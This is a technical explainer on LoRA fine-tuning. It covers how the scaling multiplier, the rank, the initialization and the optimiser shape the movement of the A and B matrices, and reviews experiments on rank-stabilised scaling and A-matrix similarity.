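# How LoRA's scaling rule and rank affect the movement of its A and B matrices

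## LoRA's two matrices and the multiplier that scales them

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method for fine-tuning a large neural network with fewer computing resources. Fine-tuning means training an already capable model a little further on narrower data, and the straightforward way changes every weight in the model. LoRA keeps those weights fixed. It adds two much smaller matrices, A and B, alongside a weight matrix, trains only those two, and adds their product to the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021). The largest model they tested was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Adapting two of the matrices in each attention layer cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes.

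LoRA starts A at random values and B at zero. After training, A is often still close to its starting values, with most of the change in B. The imbalance depends on the size of the two matrices, a fixed number that multiplies their product, and the optimiser.

How far A moves in training matters to anyone who reads a finished adapter's weights as evidence of what the model learned. If A has hardly moved, its patterns come mostly from its random initialization, and the evidence is in B.

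### The formula

Take one layer of the network, with n inputs and m outputs. Its pretrained weights form a matrix W0 with m rows and n columns. LoRA replaces W0 with

W = W0 + s·BA

where A has r rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and the multiplier s is a single number that stays fixed throughout training. An input first passes through A, the down-projection, which turns n numbers into r. B, the up-projection, then turns those r numbers into m, and the layer adds the result, times s, to its ordinary output.

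The user chooses r, the rank of the adapter. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together have 131,072, less than one percent as many. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3. Later work has tested much higher ranks, and the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* range from rank 1 to rank 512.

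The rows of A determine which input features the adapter can respond to. If an input is orthogonal to every row of A, then A maps it to zero and the adapter has no effect on it, whatever B contains. The columns of B determine which output directions the adapter can change. Adding s·BA to W0 once after training lets the model run at its original speed.

### The starting values

B starts at zero, so the product BA is zero whatever A contains, and fine-tuning begins from exactly the pretrained model. A has to start at nonzero values, because if both matrices were zero, the gradients given below would also be zero and training would never change either matrix.

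Hu and colleagues describe a Gaussian start for A. PEFT, the Hugging Face library for training adapters, instead uses a "Kaiming-uniform" start by default and offers the Gaussian as an option, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* page. Kaiming-uniform draws the values uniformly between plus and minus √(6/((1 + a²)n)), where n is the number of inputs and a is a setting. PyTorch's fine-tuning code sets a to √5, which makes the bound 1/√n. PyTorch starts the weights of any ordinary linear layer in the same range.

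So each entry of A0, the starting value of A, is uniform between −1/√n and 1/√n. A uniform variable between −k and k has variance k²/3, which makes the variance of each entry 1/(3n). *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) derives the same figure from the library defaults. A0 has r·n entries, so their squares add up to about r/3. The square root of that sum is the Frobenius norm, the usual measure of the overall size of a matrix:

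‖A0‖ ≈ √(r/3)

The size of A0 doesn't depend on the number of inputs. It is about 0.58 at rank 1, 2.3 at rank 16, 4.6 at rank 64 and 9.2 at rank 256. The approximation is close even for a single row, which is typically within one percent of its expected length when there are 4,096 inputs. That expected length is 0.58 at every rank, since a higher rank adds more rows of the same kind.

Theoretical papers often assume a slightly different initialization. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) gives the entries of A0 variance 1/n, which makes the matrix larger by a factor of √3 but doesn't change how its size depends on rank. With PEFT's Gaussian option, the spread of the entries depends on the rank, as Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* notes, so √(r/3) is the wrong baseline for an adapter initialized that way.

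### Why A has to wait for B

Training lowers a number, the loss. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W, an m × n table of how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. Full fine-tuning would use G directly, but LoRA can change W only by way of A and B. If B changes by a small amount dB and A by a small amount dA, then to first order W changes by

dW = s·(dB·A + B·dA)

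and the loss changes by the sum of the entries of G, each times the matching entry of dW. Collecting whatever multiplies dB, and then whatever multiplies dA, gives the two gradients:

gradient for B = s·G·Aᵀ

gradient for A = s·Bᵀ·G

(The raised T marks a transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns.) Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, uses the same two matrices and writes the multiplier as γ.

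The gradient for each matrix has the other matrix as a factor, which causes the asymmetry between A and B. At the first step B is zero, so the gradient for A is zero for any data, rank or multiplier. The gradient for B is s·G·A0ᵀ, which is not zero, so the first step moves only B. At the second step A has a nonzero gradient, but it is proportional to B, which is still small. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would stay zero.

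For a single training example with input x (a column of n numbers) and error signal d at the layer's output (a column of m numbers), G is d·xᵀ and the gradient for A is s·(Bᵀd)·xᵀ. The error signal reaches A only through B, so A's gradient is zero when B is all zeros. Thinking Machines point out that the learning rate for A therefore does not affect the first update of the model.

Chen and colleagues also analyse the reverse arrangement, in which B starts random and A starts at zero. A then moves first, and B starts moving only after A does. The imbalance in ordinary LoRA is therefore partly due to the convention of starting B at zero.

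### Gradient descent and Adam

After the first step, the movement of A and B depends heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate, so a gradient half as large produces a step half as large. Adam, which Hu and colleagues used and which is still the usual choice along with its close relatives, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Multiplying every gradient by a thousand leaves this quotient unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam's steps therefore depend mostly on the gradient's sign and how consistently it keeps that sign from step to step, rather than on its size. Thinking Machines estimated that each entry of A moves by about one learning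 rate per step.

The smallest possible adapter, in which A and B are single numbers a and b, illustrates the difference. Suppose a starts at 0.5 and b at 0, s is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and, for simplicity, G stays at 1. Gradient descent moves b to −0.05 and then to −0.1. It leaves a at 0.5 on the first step and moves it to 0.505 on the second, so after two steps b has travelled twenty times as far as a. A very crude approximation of Adam takes a step of exactly one learning rate in the direction opposite to the gradient's sign. This moves b to −0.1 and then to −0.2, while a stays at 0.5 on the first step and moves to 0.6 on the second. Now b has travelled only twice as far as a, and only because a started moving one step later.

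If both runs are repeated with s set to 0.1, b moves a tenth as far as before under gradient descent, and a moves a hundredth as far. Under the sign rule, a and b follow the same path as before, because s changes the size of both gradients but not their sign. However, s still affects the model, since the same values of a and b now add a tenth as much to the weight.

Much of the theory of LoRA under Adam replaces Adam with this sign rule. Chen and colleagues do so to make the equations tractable, dropping Adam's running averages and computing the loss on one example. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* treats Adam the same way in its proofs. The approximation overstates movement wherever gradients keep changing sign, because those gradients partly cancel in Adam's running average and make the real step shorter. It also does not carry over to gradient descent. The same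 paper warns that its conclusions about the multiplier may fail for plain stochastic gradient descent, and the toy example shows why they might.

### Three rules for the multiplier

Users rarely set s directly. They set a constant, alpha, and the software computes s from alpha and the rank r. In the original rule, s is alpha/r. Hu and colleagues divided by r to reduce the need to retune other settings whenever the rank changed. They also noted that under Adam, tuning alpha is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate if one scales the starting values appropriately, so they set alpha to the first rank they tried and left it there. But in ordinary use nobody rescales A0 when changing alpha, and later papers disagree with the original about whether alpha and the learning rate are then interchangeable.

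Kalajdzievski proposed dividing by the square root of the rank instead, arguing that dividing by r makes gradients collapse as the rank grows. This method, called rank-stabilised LoRA (rsLoRA), sets s to alpha/√r. PEFT includes it as an option that is off by default.

The remaining rule is a common habit of raising alpha in proportion to the rank, usually by setting it to r or 2r. The division by r then cancels, so the multiplier is 1 or 2 at every rank. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) lists both a fixed alpha of 32 or 64 and an alpha tied to the rank as practices among LoRA users. Users can easily switch from one to the other without noticing. PEFT's defaults are a rank of 8 and an alpha of 8, so s is 1. Raising only the rank to 64 lowers s to 0.125, while raising both to 64 keeps s at 1.

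With alpha at 16 for the first two rules, the multipliers are:

| Rank r | Standard LoRA: s = alpha/r, alpha = 16 | rsLoRA: s = alpha/√r, alpha = 16 | Alpha tied to rank: alpha = r, so s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 256 | 0.0625 | 1 | 1 |

The meaning of α varies between sources. Chen and colleagues use α for the multiplier itself, so their "α = 1" is the constant rule in the last column. In PEFT, an alpha of 1 at rank 64 would give a multiplier of 1/64.

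At any single rank, standard LoRA and rsLoRA differ only in the alpha value needed to produce a given multiplier. At rank 64, rsLoRA with alpha at 16 has a multiplier of 2, and so does standard LoRA with alpha at 128. Given the same data, settings and random seed, the two runs produce identical weights. In general, multiplying an rsLoRA alpha by √r gives the equivalent standard alpha. This difference in notation can make a proposal look further from existing practice than it is. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* keeps the division by r and recommends an alpha of 256√r for language models, so s = 256/√r, the same as rsLoRA with alpha at 256. This multiplier is unusually large. At rank 16 it is 64, compared with 1 for standard LoRA with alpha at 16.

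A larger alpha would therefore explain any effect of rsLoRA in a single finished adapter equally well. The two rules differ only when the rank changes and alpha is fixed. Raising the rank from 16 to 256 divides the multiplier by 16 under standard LoRA and by 4 under rsLoRA.

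## What rank-stabilised scaling keeps constant

Kalajdzievski's case for dividing alpha by √r, in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, begins with a requirement on the adapter as a whole, meaning the map from an input x to the output s·BAx. An adapter counts as rank-stabilised if it meets two conditions as r grows:

- If the entries of the input keep their typical size, so do the entries of the output.
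- If the gradient arriving at the adapter's output keeps its typical size, so does the gradient that the adapter passes back to its input.

The formal version replaces "typical size" with moments. For each power m, the average m-th power of an entry must neither grow without limit nor shrink to zero.

By Theorem 3.2 of the paper, adapters are rank-stabilised, on average over random starts, if and only if the multiplier s shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. The theorem assumes that B starts at zero, that the entries of A0 are independent with mean zero and a variance that doesn't depend on r, and that s goes to zero as r grows. If s shrinks faster than 1/√r, as alpha/r does, learning collapses at large enough ranks, and if it shrinks more slowly, learning becomes unstable.

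### Where the square root comes from

One step of plain gradient descent is enough to derive the rule. Write η for the learning rate. The gradient for B at the start is s·G·A0ᵀ, so after one step

B1 = −η·s·G·A0ᵀ

while A is still A0. On an input x, the adapter now adds

s·B1·A0·x = −η·s²·G·A0ᵀ·A0·x

The multiplier s affects the output change twice, once through the gradient that moved B and once when the layer multiplies BA by s. The rank affects it through A0ᵀ·A0. For a single training example with input x₁ and error signal d, G = d·x₁ᵀ, and the output change is d multiplied by −η·s² and by the dot product of A0x₁ and A0x. Each of the r rows of A0 contributes one term to this dot product, and the terms all have the same average, so the dot product grows in proportion to r. The output change therefore grows as s²·r, and it stays constant as the rank increases only if s falls as 1/√r.

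If the rank rises from 16 to 256 at a fixed alpha, s² falls by a factor of 256 under standard LoRA while r rises by a factor of 16, so the first update to the model is 16 times smaller. With a constant multiplier the update is 16 times larger, and under rsLoRA it doesn't change. The gradient that the adapter passes back to its input contains the same factor s²·r, so both conditions in the definition lead to the same rule.

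For later steps, Kalajdzievski shows by induction that B is still, to leading order, a sum of error signals and inputs multiplied by A0ᵀ, and that A equals A0 plus a correction of order s². The factor s²·A0ᵀ·A0 therefore remains, and the theorem applies at any point in training.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof uses plain gradient descent. Theories built on Adam-like steps support a different exponent, and in experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as rank increases when the multiplier is constant. The proof also takes r to infinity with the learning rate and number of steps fixed. PEFT's default initialization satisfies the condition on the variance of A0, but its Gaussian option doesn't.

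The theorem also assumes that the inputs and gradients reaching an adapter don't change size with rank, although in a real model they have passed through other adapters. Kalajdzievski handles this by applying the theorem layer by layer, forwards for the activations and backwards for the gradients. He concedes that the gradients may still change size if higher ranks learn better features. If higher ranks don't learn better features, there is no reason to use them. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore has to be tested experimentally.

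Averaging over random starts hides the variation between runs. In a single run, the dot product of A0x₁ and A0x differs from its average by a random amount. If c is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs, and the units are chosen so that each row contributes 1 on average when the inputs are identical, the average is r·c and the random part is roughly √r. At rank 16 with a cosine of 0.5, the average is 8 and the typical fluctuation is about 4.5. With a cosine of 0.05, the average is 0.8 and the fluctuation is about 4. So for inputs that hardly resemble the training example, the output change grows more like s²·√r, and at a cosine of 0.05 the average exceeds the typical fluctuation only above a rank of about 400.

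*RoRA* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) also derives alpha/√r from the first gradient step, but it treats the training input and the new input as independent with mean zero. It gives the variance of the output change as proportional to s⁴·r²·n. With Gaussian entries, the full sum is s⁴·r·n·(r + n + 1). When n is 4,096 and r is a few hundred at most, the term with n² dominates, so the typical size of the change grows as s²·√r. Under the paper's own assumptions, the stabilising multiplier would therefore fall only as the fourth root of the rank. The square-root rule holds only if new inputs have something in common with the training data, or if the rank is well above n.

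### The original experiments

Kalajdzievski tested the rule on Meta's open language model Llama 2, with 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a dataset of instructions and responses. The runs used AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay term), a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is the Hugging Face default, and a batch size of 32. Every linear layer in the attention and feed-forward blocks had an adapter, and the ranks tested were 4, 8, 32, 128, 512 and 2048.

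Under alpha/r, the runs converged to nearly the same perplexity at every rank, and some larger ranks did slightly worse. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Under alpha/√r, perplexity improved as the rank rose. The gradients of the trained parameters were smaller at higher ranks under alpha/r, but under alpha/√r they started at the same size for every rank and stayed within about an order of magnitude of one another.

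The gradient sizes at the start of training match the algebra. The gradient for B begins as s·G·A0ᵀ, whose size is proportional to s·√r. This size is constant across ranks under rsLoRA, but under standard LoRA it is about 23 times smaller at rank 2048 than at rank 4. However, the main runs used AdamW, whose steps hardly depend on gradient size, so smaller gradients can't by themselves explain why high-rank standard LoRA learned slowly in those runs. The more direct cause is the small multiplier s, which reduces the effect of what B and A have learned.

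The appendix varies the set-up in several ways:

- With plain stochastic gradient descent, the gradient sizes showed the same pattern. Under rsLoRA they were nearly identical across ranks for about the first 100 steps.
- GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, trained on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K with an optimiser called Adafactor, gave the same result. The standard LoRA curves for all six ranks overlapped so closely that they looked like a single run.
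- Restricting the adapters to the attention layers made little difference.
- Correcting for rank in the starting values of A alone did not work. Without a multiplier, training at rank 2048 became unstable, and with a multiplier of 1/r it was as poor as standard LoRA.

The paper's closest check to a direct test of the definition is in the appendix, where Kalajdzievski measured the average first and second moments of the activations after the adapters and before the next normalisation step. The activations looked stable under both scaling rules, with no collapse. He suggests that normalisation elsewhere in the model, the small size of the moments or the averaging over layers may have hidden a difference. The evidence that separates the two rules therefore comes from the gradients and the loss, not from the output sizes that the definition describes.

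### One learning rate for every rank

All the main runs used the same learning rate. At the same alpha, rsLoRA's multiplier at rank 2048 is about 45 times that of standard LoRA, so any advantage for rsLoRA in these runs could come from a better scaling rule or from a learning rate that was too low for standard LoRA.

Kalajdzievski anticipated this and swept six learning rates, from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻², for standard LoRA at rank 4. The best run reached a perplexity of 1.863, compared with 1.836 for rsLoRA at rank 2048 and the default learning rate. He concludes that the larger multiplier does more than boost the learning rate.

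The sweep is evidence for a narrower conclusion, that a rank-4 adapter can't match a rank-2048 adapter by learning faster, so the additional capacity is useful. It doesn't include standard LoRA at rank 2048 with a tuned learning rate, which is the run needed to answer the objection. The sweep gives some reason to expect that tuning would have improved the published rank-2048 run, because rank 4 did best at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the default, and the multiplier is 512 times smaller at rank 2048 than at rank 4.

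He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, come much closer to that missing comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B at rank 128 on 100,000 mathematics examples and tested it on GSM8K, with six learning rates for each method. Their rsLoRA runs kept the default alpha of 16, which makes the multiplier 1.41. They ran standard LoRA with alpha at 16 and again with alpha at 256. The GSM8K accuracies, in percent, were:

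| Learning rate | Standard, alpha = 16 (s = 0.125) | rsLoRA, alpha = 16 (s = 1.41) | Standard, alpha = 256 (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 61.87 | 68.34 | 72.02 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 66.49 | 71.72 | 72.40 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 72.86 | 74.91 | 74.98 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 71.65 | 75.66 | 76.57 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 73.01 | 74.75 | 74.30 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 76.12 | 1.52 | 1.29 |

At the lowest learning rate, rsLoRA beats standard LoRA with the same alpha by more than six points. When each method uses its best learning rate, standard LoRA is ahead by half a point, which is too little to mean much with one random seed. The two columns with similar multipliers have closely matching results, including the failure at the highest learning rate, even though one uses rsLoRA and the other uses standard LoRA.

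The same comparison on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, is less favourable to the small multiplier. Standard LoRA peaked at 48.63 with an alpha of 16 and at 51.30 with an alpha of 256, while rsLoRA peaked at 51.60. But on both tests, the small-multiplier runs were still improving at the highest learning rate in the sweep, so their peaks may be higher. He and colleagues conclude that a larger learning rate can partly compensate for a small fixed alpha.

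They found a similar shift at rank 8 when they tested the smaller model RoBERTa on the language-understanding benchmark GLUE. Standard LoRA had its best average, 79.66, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. rsLoRA, whose multiplier was 2.8 times larger, had its best average, 79.29, at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Other recent work supports this without testing rsLoRA directly. Lee and colleagues compared nine other LoRA variants with the original, keeping the multiplier at 1, and found that tuning the learning rate brought their best results to within one or two percent of the original's. They also surveyed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. *RoRA* has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues report 81.3 percent on commonsense questions for alpha/√r and 74.7 percent for standard LoRA, but they ran every method with settings from an earlier paper. *Post-Training Science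 for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also fixes the learning rate, at 10⁻³, while varying the rank from 8 to 128 under alpha/r with alpha at 32, though it notes that the best learning rate can change with rank.

A larger multiplier may, however, have an advantage that no learning rate reproduces. In *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization*, a sweep over alpha at rank 128 on Llama 2 gave an average score of 44.87 across mathematics, code and commonsense tests, while a sweep over learning rates gave 42.69. At rank 16 the scores were closer, at 41.49 and 40.21. The paper's rsLoRA result, 37.35 at rank 128, comes from a single learning rate, so it can't show whether the alpha/√r rule has this advantage.

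The 2023 experiments show that raising the rank without changing alpha or the learning rate gains little under standard LoRA. This result is useful because many users raise the rank this way, but it doesn't show that standard LoRA can't use a high rank.

### Equal products with different matrices

The definition of a rank-stabilised adapter concerns the adapter's output and the gradient passed back to its input. With multiplier s, the output is s·BAx and the gradient is s·(BA)ᵀ times the incoming gradient, so both depend on A and B only through their product. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so the definition does not determine A and B individually.

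Take an adapter with rank 2, three inputs and one output, and set s to 1. Suppose the rows of A0 are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Here are two ways for training to end:

| | Rows of A | B | Product BA | Relative displacement of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| A changed | (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 |

The relative displacement is the size of A − A0 divided by the size of A0. It differs completely between the two adapters, yet they give the same output for every input and pass back the same gradients. If one meets the conditions for rank stability, so does the other. The same construction works at any rank: multiply A on the left by an invertible r × r matrix, multiply B on the right by its inverse, and the product stays as it was. (Nor do the conditions fix how many directions the product effectively uses.)

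Rank stability therefore doesn't require balance between A and B, and an adapter can be rank-stabilised even when nearly all the learning happens in B. A user who freezes A at its random start and trains only B with plain gradient descent still needs s to fall as 1/√r, because the derivation above doesn't depend on A moving. Even in the proof for ordinary LoRA, where A is free to move, the correction for its movement is of order s² and vanishes as the rank grows.

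Dividing A0 by √r and dropping the multiplier produces exactly the same first update to the model as rsLoRA with alpha at 1, but the run that tried this became unstable. At rank 2048, the entries of A start about 45 times smaller than under rsLoRA, and no multiplier damps what A learns afterwards. If an Adam-like optimiser moves each entry by about one learning rate per step, A moves about 45 times further per step relative to its initial size than it does under rsLoRA. Kalajdzievski doesn't explain the instability, but this greater relative movement is a likely cause.

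## What it means for A to have barely moved, and what has been measured

Whether A "barely moved" depends on how one measures movement. Researchers use the phrase for at least four different claims, and for the same A, one claim can be true and another false.

### Four measures of movement

The most literal claim is that A has a small relative displacement:

‖A − A0‖ / ‖A0‖

For comparison, a new random matrix drawn the same way as A0 would score about 1.41. Two unrelated random matrices of this kind are nearly orthogonal, so the distance between them is about √2 times the size of either.

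Another claim is that A still responds to the same input directions as before. Those directions form the row space of A, the subspace of at most r dimensions that its rows span. Let Q0 and Q be r × n matrices with orthonormal rows that span the row spaces of A0 and A. Then

subspace overlap = ‖Q0·Qᵀ‖² / r

This overlap is the average squared cosine of the r principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is between the closest pair of directions with one from each subspace. Each later angle is between the closest such pair orthogonal to the directions already chosen. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and r/n on average if they are unrelated.

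Neither measure shows whether A has learned anything about the task. That requires a choice of input directions that matter for the task, for example the leading input directions of the gradient G of the full weight matrix. If k such directions, orthonormal, form the rows of a matrix T, the fraction of them that lies in the row space of A is

task overlap = ‖T·Qᵀ‖² / k

A fresh random A scores r/n on average. Saying that A has learned nothing useful means that the trained A scores no higher than this, and whether that is true depends on T.

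The remaining claim concerns the layer's output. A is the sum of A0 and everything training has added to it, so the adapter's output on an input x splits exactly into two parts:

s·BAx = s·BA0x + s·B(A − A0)x

If the part that passes through A's updates is small, then A's movement hardly matters to the model, however large it looks in the weights. With squared size as the measure of each part, which this section calls its energy, the comparison is

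update share = average of ‖B(A − A0)x‖² / average of ‖BAx‖²

where both averages run over the inputs. The multiplier s cancels. This measure depends on B and on the data, so nobody can compute it from A and A0 alone.

### Cases where the measures disagree

Take an adapter with rank 16 and 4,096 inputs, started with PEFT's defaults, so that ‖A0‖ is about 2.3. Suppose also that B's columns are orthogonal and equally long, which makes the size of the output proportional to the size of Ax. Let u be a single input direction that matters for the task. Four changes to A give these results:

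| Change to A | Relative displacement | Overlap with the row space of A0 | Task overlap for u | Update share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry doubled | 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 25% |
| Rows swapped in pairs | 1.41 | 1 | 0.004 | 200% |
| Small addition along u | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 1% for a typical input, about 98% for an input along u |
| Fresh random matrix | 1.41 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 200% |

Doubling A from its initial value A0 moves it by a distance equal to the norm of A0 but leaves its row space unchanged. The updates then supply half of A's output and a quarter of the output's energy (its squared norm). A0 supplies another quarter of the energy, and the remaining half comes from the cross term between A0's output and that of the updates.

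Swapping A's rows moves it even further, but any invertible mixing of the rows leaves the row space unchanged, so A has learned nothing about u. The update share can exceed 100 percent because the updates and A0's contribution largely cancel.

The small addition is the most important case for anyone who reads adapters as evidence, because A has barely moved by the first two measures, yet its response to inputs along u has changed almost completely. The addition is 0.23·v·uᵀ, where v is a column of 16 numbers with length 1. A0 maps u to a vector of length about 2.3/64, or 0.036, because its size is spread over 4,096 input directions. The addition maps u to a vector of length 0.23, more than six times as long. Fifteen of the sixteen directions in the row space stay where they were and the last tilts towards u by about 22 degrees, so the overlap with A0's row space hardly falls. The task overlap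 is nevertheless about 35 times the chance level.

Training tends to produce changes of this form. On a single example with input x, plain gradient descent moves every row of A along x. If many inputs share a strong common direction, A's updates accumulate along that direction.

Displacement can also overstate the effect of A's movement. If one column of B is zero, the matching row of A can move anywhere without changing the output.

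### Norms depend on the factorisation

Any invertible r × r matrix C turns one pair of matrices into another with the same product:

BA = (BC)(C⁻¹A)

If C is ten times the identity matrix, the new A is ten times smaller and the new B ten times larger. The ratio of their norms changes by a factor of 100, but the model behaves exactly as before. A statement such as "B ended up larger than A" therefore describes the particular matrices a training run produced, not the change it made to the model.

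The row space doesn't have this problem. Every row of C⁻¹A is a linear combination of the rows of A, and multiplying by C recovers the original rows, so both matrices have the same row space. Similarly, BC has the same column space as B.

Relative displacement is still meaningful for a training run whose A0 is known, because the run fixes the factorisation. It loses its meaning if someone later rewrites the adapter BA as (BC)(C⁻¹A), for example to balance the sizes of the two matrices, and then compares the new A with the old A0. Replacing A0 with C⁻¹A0 as well keeps the split of the output the same, since (BC)(C⁻¹A0) = BA0. The relative displacement generally still changes, because C⁻¹ may stretch some rows more than others.

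The subspace overlap can also be misleading, because it counts all r directions equally, although B may use only a few of them. In a rank-16 adapter whose product BA has an effective rank of 2, A could have an overlap of 0.9 with its initial subspace even though the two directions B mainly uses have turned a long way.

### The measurements and their settings

*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) compared the subspaces of adapters trained from different random seeds and on different tasks. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (Ban and Ji, 2025) did the same on a much larger model and also compared each adapter with an early checkpoint of itself. *Stable-LoRA* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tracked the norms of A and B during training. The most recent study, *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric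 Learning Rates* (Liao and Yu, 2026), measured how much of the output passes through A0 and how much through A's updates.

| Study | Model and data | Rank | Multiplier s | Learning rate | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, four GLUE tasks | 8 and 16 in the GLUE results | 2 | Not given for this experiment | Subspace overlap |
| Ban and Ji | LLaMA2-7B, Dolly-15K instructions | 8 | Update written as BA, with no separate s | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Subspace overlap, column lengths and directions |
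| Wu and colleagues | Qwen-2 0.5B, HellaSwag | 8 | Best value from a search over 2 to 64 | Best value from a search over 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴ | Frobenius norms |
| Liao and Yu | Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B, 10,000 mathematics examples | 8 by default on the 8B model | 1 by default | 10⁻⁵ for A by default, often much higher for B | Output energy |

These measurements all used low ranks. None of them compares two multipliers on the same model, so they can't show how A's movement changes between alpha/r and alpha/√r.

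### Shared seeds explain why A matrices look alike

Researchers who train several adapters on one model have noticed that the A matrices are very similar. As Ban and Ji recount, HydraLoRA (2024) uses one A with several B matrices for this reason. FedSA-LoRA (2025) does something comparable in federated fine-tuning, where several clients train on private data and a server combines the results. The clients send only their A matrices to the server. Both methods are based on the idea that A holds knowledge common to all the tasks.

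If so, two adapters trained on the same task should have similar A matrices even when they start from different random values. But A matrices could also be similar because they started from the same random values and never moved far from them. Distinguishing these explanations requires varying the seed and the task separately.

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues compared trained A and B matrices across runs of RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters. They trained on the paraphrase task MRPC with five seeds, on four different tasks from one shared start, and on the same four tasks from different starts. They measured similarity with a form of canonical correlation, which for adapters of equal rank is the subspace overlap defined above, because it doesn't depend on the factorisation. The A matrices were similar when they had the same start, even though the tasks differed, and dissimilar when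 they had different starts, even on the same task. The B matrices were similar only when the task was the same.

Ban and Ji found the same pattern for A on LLaMA2-7B, which they trained on classification and summarisation examples from the Dolly-15K dataset. They put adapters only on the query projection, one of the matrices in each attention layer. They repeated the test in a federated setting with two clients that each had 1,493 examples of different kinds of task. Again, the A matrices resembled each other only when they shared a seed. The same task with a new seed produced a very different row space, which is good evidence against the shared-knowledge reading.

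Ban and Ji found that the B matrices stayed relatively similar even across tasks, whereas Zhu and colleagues found them dissimilar. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. The Dolly tasks both require written answers in a common instruction format, while the four GLUE tasks require different labels or scores.

The first gradient step explains why B should depend less on the seed than A does. After that step, A still equals its random initialization A0, while B is −η·s·G·A0ᵀ. Each column of B is a mixture of the columns of G, so the output directions come from the data and A0 determines only the proportions.

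However, A matrices from different seeds can look dissimilar even when they have learned something. Suppose two adapters with different seeds have both learned the direction u to the extent shown in the table of cases, so that each has a task overlap of 0.14. The expected overlap between their row spaces rises only from about 0.004 to about 0.005, which is too small a difference to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. The seed comparisons therefore support the claim that most of the row space comes from A0, but they provide little evidence about whether A has learned a few task-relevant directions.

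### Before and after training

Comparing an adapter with its own earlier state is more direct. Ban and Ji did this on the summarisation task. They used the checkpoint from the second training step as the starting point, because B is zero before training and has no subspace to compare. For A, this checkpoint is close to the initial state, since A doesn't move at the first step, and under an Adam-like optimiser one step at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ changes an entry by about 3 percent of its typical starting size. They found that A's subspace stayed highly similar to its starting point through the end of training, while B's changed much more.

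They also measured changes column by column, which comes closer to measuring displacement. They report the average change in column length and the average of 1 minus the cosine between each column's old and new versions. A column of A holds the adapter's r responses to a single input feature. A's columns changed mostly in length and hardly in direction, and B accounted for most of the directional change. The change in length is an absolute number, so readers need to compare it with the typical initial length of a column, which for A is only about 0.026 with PEFT's default initialization, 4,096 inputs and rank 8.

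Qwen2-7B showed the same pattern after training on 3,000 English examples from a multilingual dataset. The run lasted three epochs at a batch size of 32, which is at most about 280 steps. A could still have moved much further, because 280 full steps of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in one direction would carry an entry about nine times its typical starting size. If the optimiser was Adam-like and the learning rate stayed near that value, most of the steps must have cancelled each other out. A run this short is weak evidence about adapters trained for many thousands of steps.

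Ban and Ji then tested which matrix is worth sharing. They gave eight federated clients one language task each and scored every client on all eight with ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a maximum of 100. The average was 66.32 when the clients shared B and 44.30 when they shared A. In their main federated comparison, sharing B gave 82.51 and FedSA-LoRA, which shares A, gave 81.15. The large gap in the first test suggests that B holds most of what transfers between clients, but the main comparison shows that sharing A can still work well.

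### What changes when A starts at zero

Zhu and colleagues also ran their similarity experiment with A starting at zero and B at random values, and the pattern mostly reversed. But the A matrices that started at zero were less similar to each other, on average, than the B matrices were in ordinary LoRA. They took this remaining asymmetry as further evidence that B matters more.

That residual difference needs caution because Zhu and colleagues drew B from a uniform distribution in the reversed runs, and their GLUE results show that such a start can train badly. At rank 8, the average score was 69.3 with a uniform B and a zero A, compared with 87.2 for the usual random A and zero B. A likely reason is that B has only eight inputs at rank 8, so the Kaiming-uniform formula would start its entries far larger than A's usually are. With random orthonormal matrices instead, the average was 87.7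 with B at zero and 87.6 with A at zero. The model can evidently learn about as well with either matrix starting at zero, although the finished matrices look quite different.

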